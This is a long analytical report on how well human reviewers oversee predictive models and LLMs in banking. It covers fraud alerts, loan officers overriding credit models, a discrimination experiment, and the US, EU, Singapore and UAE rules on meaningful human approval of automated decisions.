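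The biggest gap is that people and LLMs advised separately in the fraud-warning experiment, so nobody reviewed an LLM's warning. A person who reads a well-argued warning before answering the investor might recognise more frauds than she would alone and find it easier to stand firm. But she might also overrule the warning because the investor sounds well informed.

If an LLM really warned against every fraud, such a reviewer would be wrong every time she removed a warning. She could improve the result only by endorsing sound, legitimate investments that the LLM had not recommended. A bank could therefore let an employee add an endorsement on her own but require a colleague's agreement before she removes a fraud warning.

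The savings bank study suggests that an employee could also deliver the warning. The manager's name had its clearest effect on the two loans that customers were advised to avoid. If this also holds for scams, a customer might be more likely to stop a payment when a named employee passes on the LLM's warning than when the same text appears in the app. A bank could test this by randomly choosing which form of warning to use for each suspicious payment. If 20% of fraud victims went ahead with the payment after a warning in the app and 10% after one from an employee, the bank would need about 200 confirmed frauds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

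## Loan officers who may overrule a model

A fraud analyst who closes an alert often never learns whether she was right. A loan officer has a better chance of finding out, because the borrower either repays or defaults. If the lender also records the model's recommendation and the officer's decision, it can check whether the model or the officer was right when they disagreed. The three main studies in this section concern models that predict how well an applicant would repay or how profitable a loan would be, and none of them tested a language model.

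A lender can begin with *p*, the share of an officer's overrides that turn out to be right. For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy formula then simplifies to:

change in accuracy = override rate × (2*p* − 1)

Overruling therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the model is right 90% of the time, random overrides would be right 10% of the time. An officer whose overrides are right 40% of the time is much better than chance at spotting the model's errors, but she still lowers accuracy. The German savings bank's advisers were probably in this position. If an officer overrules the model for reasons unrelated to its errors, such as sympathy for certain applicants, only about 10% of the overrides will be right.

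### A few corrections in the right places

*The Power of Disagreement* describes a field experiment in which loan officers could see a model's recommendation when deciding on applications. Tian Lu of Arizona State University explains the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The model was highly accurate, so officers were usually right to follow it. They improved on it in a fairly small number of cases where it had made a mistake, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

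The experiment varied whether officers could see the main factors behind the model's recommendation. Seeing them hardly changed how often officers overruled the model, but it made their overrides more likely to be right. For example, if officers overruled 5% of recommendations in both cases, and seeing the factors raised the share of right overrides from 40% to 60%, overruling would go from lowering accuracy by one percentage point to raising it by one.

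Lu gives no figures in the interview for the number of officers, the model's accuracy or the override rate, so the size of the gain is unclear. He says officers were much more likely to disagree with the model when its recommendation conflicted with their own judgement and the factors behind it seemed to contradict each other or the case. For example, a model might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing her long record of punctual repayments as one of the main factors. Overrides in such cases were also much more likely to improve the decision.

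Officers need enough information of their own to notice a contradiction like this. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, a related field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the model's explanations. The combination led them to rethink cases and reduced gender bias. The amount of information may be one reason explanations helped here but not in the experiments with fraud analysts, though those differed in many other ways.

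When the factors behind a predictive model's score visibly clash, reviewers have a warning sign. A language model may not give them one, because it writes an argument for its recommendation and can leave out whatever doesn't fit. Sharma's fraud agent gave a coherent rationale for every correct decision it overturned.

The officers' corrections helped mainly by reducing the number of creditworthy applicants who were refused, without significantly increasing bad loans. Lu considers this a gain in fairness as well as accuracy. Measuring it is hard because it requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and Lu does not explain in the interview how the researchers established this.

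### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made the loan decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made them based on the model's recommendations.

The lender had two reasons to bring people back. Regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, so higher rates could no longer make up for a borrower's risk. Competition also pushed the lender towards new kinds of client, and it expected facts outside the data to matter more for them.

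An application now goes through these steps:

1. A customer officer helps the applicant to apply and collects documents such as financial statements.
2. The model assesses the application using more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or rejection, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. It suggests these terms even if it recommends rejection.
3. The lender assigns the application to a loan officer at random. She holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer.
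4. The loan officer approves or rejects the application, sets the terms and writes down her reasons.

Half an hour of conversation gives the loan officer a real chance to learn information the model didn't have. It also makes her review much more thorough than that of a level-1 analyst, who usually has a few minutes for each alert.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The officers also lent more on average than the model recommended (161,846 yuan against 126,947), at lower interest (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17).

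The loans that officers approved against the model's advice were smaller, carried lower interest and earned less profit than the loans that both the officers and the model approved. The officers may still have been right to approve them, because a loan that earns less than others can be worth making if the lender has no better use for the money.

### Why the officers' profit is uncertain

Chen and colleagues estimate that, over all loans, the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with the 12,109 yuan the lender would have earned by following the model. The officers lowered profit on about 43% of the loans. The officers' average comes from actual outcomes, but the model's depends on assumptions about what borrowers would have done on its terms.

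The most important assumption is that a client with a lower credit limit would have borrowed proportionally less. In one of the study's examples, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest. The officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, and the client borrowed 100,000. Chen and colleagues assume that she would have borrowed only 50,000 under the model's limit, although it would have allowed the full 100,000. The last row of the table shows the profit if she had borrowed the same amount.

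| Terms | Amount borrowed (yuan) | Profit (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's terms, actual loan | 100,000 | 5,933 |
| Model's terms, client borrows half as much | 50,000 | 3,491 |
| Model's terms, client borrows the same | 100,000 | 6,982 |

The officer added about 2,440 yuan under the first assumption and lost about 1,050 under the second. Chen and colleagues consider the second unrealistic because clients with higher limits borrow more. That is true on average in their data, but clients who need more money may also ask for higher limits. The officers' estimated advantage comes mainly from the difference in loan amounts, so it depends heavily on which assumption is used.

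For loans that the model recommended rejecting, Chen and colleagues also assume that the lender would have lent the model's suggested amount to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and that this other borrower would have repaid, or failed to repay, just like the actual one. If an officer approves a bad borrower whom the model had rejected, the estimate for the model therefore includes a bad loan too, and reflects little of the benefit of rejecting that borrower.

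There were also too few real losses to test whether officers or the model judged risk better. The lender nearly always recovers at least the money it lent, partly by contacting relatives or business partners of borrowers who don't pay. The profit formula does not subtract the cost of this effort, so it may overstate the profit on loans to people who repay only under pressure.

A randomised experiment on trade credit, which lets a company's customers pay for goods later, provides stronger evidence that discretion can help. In *Machine + man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 lenders that relied on a machine-generated risk model, and gave half of them more freedom to depart from its recommendations. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, this freedom led to a greater reduction in credit risk. Because the lenders were assigned at random, differences between them are unlikely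 to explain the result. But trade credit is short-term and has no explicit interest rate, so the benefit may not be the same for loans.

### Refused applicants have no outcome

If an officer refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. The Chinese lender cannot even count these refusals afterwards, because privacy rules bar it from keeping data on refused applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison. According to the lender, officers rarely refuse applicants whom the model approves, so nearly all the missing cases are applications that both the officer and the model refused. In those cases, the officer did not change the model's decision.

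This is reasonable for estimating the officers' effect on profit, but the missing cases are needed to know how often officers overruled the model, because the 61% is a share of approved loans only. Suppose officers approved 3,900 applicants whom the model had rejected and 2,500 whom it had approved, which gives the same 61%. The officers overruled 39% of the model's rejections if it rejected 10,000 people in all, but only about 10% if it rejected 40,000.

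The error-catch rate is also unknown. To calculate it, the lender would need to know how many creditworthy applicants the model rejected, and the officer may have refused many of them too.

Random assignment offers a partial solution, because it gives strict and lenient officers similar applicants. Suppose each of two officers receives 100 applicants whom the model has rejected. The strict officer approves 20, of whom two default. The lenient one approves 30, of whom six default. If the lenient officer approves the same kinds of people as the strict one plus some others, then about four of the ten additional borrowers default. The estimated default rate among people whom only the lenient officer would approve is therefore 40%. This estimate does not cover the 70 whom neither officer would approve. A lender could learn about them only by approving a small random sample and accepting the losses.

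### When officers did better or worse

The comparison between kinds of loan depends less on the assumptions about profit, provided that any errors in the estimates are similar for each kind. In the table, Chen and colleagues compare the officers' contribution to profit, relative to the model, on loans with and without a given feature. A figure of +0.46 means that officers contributed 0.46 yuan more per 100 yuan lent on loans with the feature than on loans without it. Their average contribution over all loans was 0.21 yuan per 100 yuan lent.

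| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Approved during the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Officer was behind the usual number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
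| Borrower came from the officer's home province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

The positive results fit the idea that officers have information the model lacks. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of building work on the family home, which was now finished. A model given only the rising debt might well overestimate her risk.

An officer's contribution was lower for borrowers from her home province, which suggests favouritism. Officers could not choose these borrowers, since the lender assigned applications at random. Chen and colleagues point out that the contribution should have been higher if a shared background had helped the officer understand a borrower's situation.

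The researchers attribute the largest negative effect, on borrowers with other loans, to algorithm aversion. They reason that the model should be better at these complicated cases, so officers ought to defer to it more. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". However, whether a borrower has other loans doesn't measure the officer's attitude to the model. An officer might respect the model and still find such cases difficult.

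The lender pressured its officers to approve loans, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. In July 2024 the lender began giving equal weight in officers' evaluations to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the past 12 months. The disadvantage on loans to people from the officer's home province then shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 yuan per 100, and the benefit of noting family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79.

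Under the new evaluation rule, however, losses on borrowers with other loans grew from 1.32 to 1.72 yuan, and decisions during the busiest hours, which had been no worse than others, now cost 0.60 yuan. Officers responsible for loan quality may trust their own judgement more, even where the model is better, and may find the work more tiring. The comparison covers only two halves of a year, and the lender separated its loan department from sales at around the same time, so the rule may not be the only cause.

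### Two models, one of them discriminatory

An officer who favours people from home introduces a bias that the model may not have. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the opposite case, in which the model discriminates and the reviewer could correct it (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

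The researchers first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to play applicants. In the lending task, each received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and then decided how much to pay back. The hiring task measured how many sums they could do in five minutes. All the applicants completed both tasks before anyone reviewed them, so the researchers knew how each had performed, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes.

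The researchers then trained two predictive models for each task. The generic model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The fair model left out gender and nationality. For lending, its measured accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 91.7% for the generic model. Both figures may be too high because the researchers did not set aside data for a final test.

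In the summer of 2023, 705 banking and 706 human-resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third decided without a model. The others saw grades from one of the models for each characteristic and for the applicant overall. The researchers told users of the generic model that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each banker according to how much one of her chosen borrowers repaid.

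### What "55%" means

In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues state that the professionals followed the model's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The conference paper states more precisely that they chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model graded that applicant two points higher than the other. The abstract's figure therefore doesn't mean that the advice decided more than half of their choices.

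With two applicants, someone who ignores the grades and tosses a coin also picks the higher-graded one 50% of the time. If a share *f* of choices simply follow the model and the rest are split evenly, then:

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.55, so *f* = 0.10

By this rough calculation, the grades decided about one choice in ten. A rubber-stamper would have picked the higher-graded applicant every time.

The professionals did not correct the model either, since they followed the discriminatory model about as often as the other one. Someone correcting it would have overruled it more often, especially when an applicant's higher grade came from gender or nationality. If a model is right 80% of the time and a reviewer overrules 45% of its recommendations regardless of whether they are right, the final decisions are right only 53% of the time. So it is unsurprising that the professionals earned no more with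 a model than without one, although most would have earned more by always following it.

This small influence still changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women when they had no model, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also shifted their choices against Italians. A small push in the same direction across many decisions can change the overall result, even if most reviewers are unaware of it.

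Before making their choices, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overruled the fair model partly to suit these preferences. But the preferences influenced choices about as much with the fair model as with the generic model or no model at all. The professionals may therefore have been choosing much as they would have without advice, rather than deliberately overruling it.

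The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), finds no difference in how participants rated the two models' fairness. A bank that asked its staff whether each model seemed fair could therefore have received the same reassuring answer about both.

### Errors or preferences

The three studies differ on whether reviewers overrule a model because it is wrong or because they prefer something else. In Lu's experiment, the helpful overrides targeted the model's errors. At the Chinese lender, officers seem to have corrected some errors using what they learned in the meeting, but they also favoured people from home and approved more than they should have when they were behind their colleagues. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers' choices reflected their own preferences and showed little sign of tracking the model's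 errors.

The reviewers' information probably explains part of the difference. The Chinese officers could ask an applicant about a lawsuit, and the evaluators studied by Lu and Zhang did best when they had a lot of information. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its models no facts that the reviewers lacked, but the reviewers had no extra facts either, so they could hardly know which of two strangers would repay more than the model predicted. Sharma's fraud agent was in a similar position.

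The bankers knew that the generic model used gender and nationality, so a lack of information cannot explain why they did not correct the discrimination. Their pay might explain it. They were paid based on repayment and not on fairness, so they had no financial reason to reject a discriminatory recommendation that looked profitable. A bank that wants its reviewers to prevent discrimination would have to tell them to do so and evaluate them on it.

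A lender can check its own records for signs of an officer's personal preferences. Suppose that, among applicants the model rejected, an officer approves 20% of those from her home province and 10% of the rest. If 12% of the borrowers she approved from her home province default, compared with 6% of the others she approved, she is probably applying a lower standard to people from home. If 6% of both groups default, she may know something useful about the applicants from home. The comparison needs many loans and can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways.

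### What limits reviewers at work

Thirteen of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment later gave interviews. They thought they were better than a model at judging individual circumstances and qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. But they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Such reviewers are unlikely to object if a guideline or model leads to unfair decisions that benefit the company. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the whole profession, and some of them worked in human resources, not banking.

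They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a model. "Use your judgement" gives an officer little protection if she overrules a recommendation and the borrower defaults. A more useful rule would list the grounds for an override, such as a fact missing from the data or a contradiction in the model's reasons, and require her to record which one applies. Lu similarly recommends that banks set rules for when officers may overrule a model, then review how overrides affect wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections.

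In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) at the Humboldt Institute in Berlin studied the wider organisation around consumer lending. They used roundtables, expert interviews and a map of the people and systems involved in a credit decision. They argue that banks should not hold a reviewer liable unless she has the means to influence the outcome. Those means depend on things she doesn't control, including her workload and how well she understands what the system has already decided. Management's aims may also conflict with what customer-facing staff need to carry them out.

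Züger and colleagues propose treating the handling of special cases as a separate human role in automated lending. An employee in this role would focus on applicants whose circumstances the system handles badly, instead of approving many ordinary cases. This fits the evidence from the Chinese lender, where officers seemed most useful when they could explain something unusual. However, someone has to recognise which cases are special, and a model may give high confidence scores to exactly the cases it gets wrong.

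The interviewed professionals also complained that they received no feedback on whether their decisions or the model's were correct. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. Collecting enough data can take years, because a lender needs about 195 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an officer who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. The Chinese officers approved an average of 792 loans each in 2024, most of them against the model's advice, so they would make 195 overrides in about five months, but the lender would still have to wait for the loans to run. An officer who handled 800 applications a year and overruled 5% of the recommendations would need almost five years to make that many.

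## What regulators require of the model's testing and of the human approver

A bank can measure how often its reviewers catch a model's errors, for example by planting test cases or checking how loans turned out. Whether it must do so depends on the country, the kind of model and the decision. US regulators have written most about testing predictive models, and none described what it expects of people who approve an LLM's output until one did in November 2026. EU law has more rules on when human review counts, but several of them do not apply to an analyst who closes a fraud alert.

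### US guidance on models leaves out language models

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions that rely on a model's output. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026, letter SR 26-2), the 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering is also replaced. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

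The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A predictive model that scores payments is a clear example. The definition excludes simple rules that don't use such theory. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover LLMs or the agents built on them.

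The guidance therefore covers only part of many real systems. If a US bank copied Monzo's design, the guidance would cover the predictive models that score the payment and the questionnaire, but not the LLM that reads the customer's answers. The LLM would still matter indirectly, because the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so anyone validating the questionnaire model would have to ask how reliable the LLM's ratings are. If the LLM instead recommended closing the alert and an analyst approved that recommendation, no predictive model would use the LLM's output, and the guidance would not cover this step.

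For the models it covers, the guidance describes three parts of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness:** examining the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental tests. Where the theory is hard to assess, the bank can compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis:** comparing the model's outputs, for instance in a backtest, with what later happened, which a bank seldom learns for closed alerts.
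- **Ongoing monitoring:** checking whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise the model and can get it changed. These experts need the right knowledge, enough independence from the developers and enough standing in the bank. They judge whether the bank should use the model in this way, and they are separate from the analysts who approve its recommendations one alert at a time. Requirements in the guidance are much lighter for people who use a model's output, who mainly need to understand its limits and supplement it with other information.

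The 2011 guidance was stricter than the revised version. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, notes that banks previously had to review each model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no interval. It also covers validators' independence and the testing of vendors' models in less detail. A bank that ignores the new guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

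### The duties that remain

LLMs are still regulated even though the guidance excludes them. The same footnote tells banks to use their general risk management and governance to decide what controls such tools need. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices", the standard term in US banking law for conduct that endangers a bank. For alerts, the most important law is the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report known or suspected crimes and suspicious transactions related to money laundering. This duty is the same whether an analyst, a predictive model or an LLM closed the alert.

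The OCC issued a consent order against a New York bank over a triage system that "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that should have gone to further review, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The OCC also found weaknesses in the bank's independent testing and staffing.

A much larger case concerned the step before review, in which software decides which alerts become cases. In a December 2024 order, the OCC found that Bank of America had systematically failed to set appropriate thresholds for this step in its transaction-monitoring system and had too few resources for investigations. In October 2026, three US authorities imposed more than $1.21 billion in penalties on the bank for violating money-laundering and sanctions law. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that miscalibrated monitoring was again among the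 main findings. When the bank finally lowered its thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and to need about 750 more staff.

Neither case is known to have involved an LLM, but a bank that uses one to close alerts could make the same mistake. According to the article, Bank of America set its thresholds partly to suit its staffing, and for most of the period it had no objective limit on how many true cases the system could miss. A bank that gives its analysts 20 seconds per closure because it has too few of them to allow more is also letting staffing determine how many cases it misses.

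More specific rules for LLMs may follow. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request imposes no duties but often comes before new rules. It was still planned in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and seems not to have appeared by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns how the agency examines banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

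### What US examiners look for in an approver

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework creates no new requirements and mostly covers what a bank "may" or "could" do, but it gives the clearest US description so far of a useful human approver.

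According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC distinguishes human approval from a human "on the loop", where the system acts independently but a person monitors it and can step in. In both cases, the reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or stop what the system does. Approval that is little more than clicking a button may not count as meaningful oversight.

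A reviewer can fail on any one of these conditions. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides lacked authority. An investigator who sees only an LLM's summary lacks information, even if she has expertise and plenty of time.

The framework also has four risk tiers that examiners can use to decide how closely to look at a system. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors, including the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how independently the system acts. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) includes systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses that may get closer attention.

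In lending, human involvement appears to lower the tier the OCC assigns to a system. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC places real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting one tier below. A bank therefore has a reason to describe its system as only assisting. If its loan officers approve every recommendation, the system belongs in the top tier, and a bank that treated it as lower-tier will have given it too few controls.

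Examiners were already asking about approval before the framework came out. In June, CNA reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about human oversight and having them map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. By October they were also asking how banks approve AI agents' actions and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Steptoe advises banks to have override procedures, test results and incident records ready.

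### When a score is already the decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises them or if the customer has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can give her view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

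So if an approver merely signs, the bank's decision still falls under Article 22. That does not make it illegal, but the bank needs one of the three justifications and has to provide the safeguards that go with it.

The EU data-protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) explain what keeps a decision out of Article 22. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. LLM summaries could make this last condition hard to meet. An investigator who reads only a short report on a card payment from FIA, the Ben-Gurion University system, has not considered all the data.

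The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender refused the loan after receiving the score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in outline. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

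The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and the agency did not have to. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The judgment concerned a predictive score that one company sold to another. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a bank's own model, and to an LLM that recommends rejecting a customer, but the Court has not decided such a case. It also did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. A court would have to ask what the reviewer looked at and whether she would have noticed an error. It could not judge by her agreement with the model alone, because even a perfect reviewer rarely overrules an accurate model.

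The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. By that standard, a careful reviewer who overrules too many correct recommendations would fail. But the EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law, and Article 22 does not require oversight to improve decisions.

Article 22 covers decisions that seriously affect the customer, such as freezing or closing her account. It rarely applies when an analyst dismisses an alert as harmless, because nothing happens to the customer. Dismissing an alert by mistake still does harm, but usually to someone else, such as the person whose stolen money passes through the account.

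### Money-laundering decisions from July 2027

Article 76(5) of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, lets banks make decisions using automated processes, including AI, on three conditions. The systems may use only data that the bank collected under the regulation's rules on customer checks. Customers must be able to obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. Certain decisions also need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.

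Human intervention is mandatory for decisions to:

- start, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning a one-off for someone who is not a regular customer;
- increase or decrease the checks that the bank applies to a customer.

The regulation does not define "meaningful", but the stated purpose helps to interpret it, because an approver who has no way of finding an error can hardly ensure that a decision is accurate. This makes the test somewhat stricter than the GDPR's, under which it may be enough that a competent person actually considered the case. It is still unsettled how much the intervention must improve accuracy.

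Whether the list covers an analyst's decision to close an alert depends on the alert. If a new customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, dismissing the match is part of the decision to accept her, so the condition should apply. It probably does not apply when the analyst closes an alert on an existing customer's payment, because the bank does not reconsider the relationship. Treating every such closure as a decision to maintain the relationship would be a very broad reading of the text, though a supervisor could argue for it. If the analyst escalates the alert and the bank then closes the account, the condition clearly applies.

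A bank could therefore need careful human review before it turns a customer away, but none under this article before it closes an alert on an existing customer who is laundering money. The bank would still have to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and a supervisor could fault it for the alerts it missed.

### The AI Act covers credit scores but not fraud alerts

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (which the Act calls "automation bias"), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

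These rules set out what the reviewer must be able to do, and a bank could meet many of them with a good screen, a training course and a clear job description. But making reviewers aware of a model's risks may not change their decisions much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning bankers that the model could lead to discrimination did not make them correct it.

Article 14 does not apply to most of the arrangements in banking. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but explicitly excludes those used to detect financial fraud. An LLM that helps to decide on a consumer loan is therefore normally high-risk, while one that recommends closing a fraud alert is not. The list also does not mention banks' money-laundering alerts, sanctions screening or investment advice. Loans to companies fall outside it because the credit entry covers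 only individuals.

These duties do not apply yet, even for consumer loans. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore's approach is closer to the American one. In The Business Times, the MongoDB executive Pan describes two documents from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. In its AI risk guidelines, MAS urges institutions to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. Its *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework* gives more detailed guidance on how to authorise and record an agent's actions and when to escalate them to a person. On Pan's description,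 human approval matters most where a mistake would do the most damage, and the bank has to justify where it requires approval.

In the United Arab Emirates, human review can come after the decision. The central bank's February 2026 guidance requires banks to let customers ask for an explanation or a human review of AI-generated decisions and challenge inaccurate ones, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE banks urged to focus on client outcomes* (2026). This helps a customer whose payment the bank has blocked, but it cannot catch a wrongly closed alert, because the customer never learns about the alert and a criminal would have no reason to complain.

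In the same article, Yannick Decaumont, who runs the Middle East business of the software company CREALOGIX, advises banks to track how often advisers override AI recommendations and why. He thinks a very low rate may mean that advisers are not questioning the recommendations enough. A very low rate is a reasonable warning sign for investment proposals, where a model will often miss something the adviser knows. It is less useful for fraud alerts, where errors can be much rarer.

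### What an adviser is responsible for

The rules on investment recommendations don't depend on the kind of model. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest applies to brokers who recommend securities to private individuals. A broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand a recommendation's risks, rewards and costs, and must have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in the particular client's best interest. Both the firm and the individual broker have this duty, so a broker who doesn't understand a recommendation can't justify it by saying that the model proposed it.

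The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has its own suitability rule for recommendations that Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover, such as those to institutions. FINRA's Rule 3110 adds a second reviewer, a licensed supervisor called a registered principal, who must review the firm's securities transactions and leave a written record, though the firm can choose which ones to review closely based on risk. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) reminds firms that its rules apply as usual when they use LLMs.

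EU law places responsibility mainly on the firm. Under the rules implementing MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. Advisers must have the necessary knowledge and competence. Before a retail client invests, the firm must give her a report explaining how the advice fits her goals, finances and willingness to bear losses. Ross and Lo's test with web search suggests that an LLM could write this report convincingly even if the advice is poor.

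MiFID also requires firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that client information is reliable, including checks for consistency and obvious inaccuracies. This duty addresses a weakness that Bakshi and colleagues found. If a client's risk answer has jumped since last year, an adviser who asks about it before accepting the model's proposal serves the rule's purpose. But a changed answer is not necessarily an obvious inaccuracy, so it is unclear whether she must ask.

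Both systems judge suitability client by client. If a proposal suits the client, neither system makes the adviser responsible for noticing that one changed answer would have produced a very different proposal. The firm is responsible for detecting that through its own testing and supervision.

### Two hundred closures a day

Suppose an LLM recommends closing 200 alerts a day, and an analyst approves each one after 20 seconds. She reads the LLM's summary, can open the file but seldom does, and has the authority to refuse. The work takes her 67 minutes, but it would take 17 to 33 hours if she spent the five to ten minutes per alert that Sanction Scanner gives for a level-1 review. Even if she did nothing else in an eight-hour day, she would have only 2.4 minutes for each alert.

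If 10 in 9,000 of these closures are true cases, as in the earlier example, she sees one about every four and a half working days, or about 49 in a 220-day working year. Each comes with a plausible reason for closing it.

| Rule | Does it cover these closures? | Would 20 seconds each count as review? |
|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance (2026) | No, because an LLM makes the recommendation | It sets no test for approvers |
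| OCC examiner framework | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises | Doubtful, mainly because of her capacity and information |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Rarely, since a closure does not harm the customer | Probably not, if she considers only the summary |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76(5) | Mainly for matches on new customers | Probably not, but "meaningful" is undefined |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | The question does not arise |
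| MAS guidelines and framework | Probably | Depends on the risk of the alerts |
| UAE guidance | Only if a customer asks for a review | Her approval is not the review that the customer can request |

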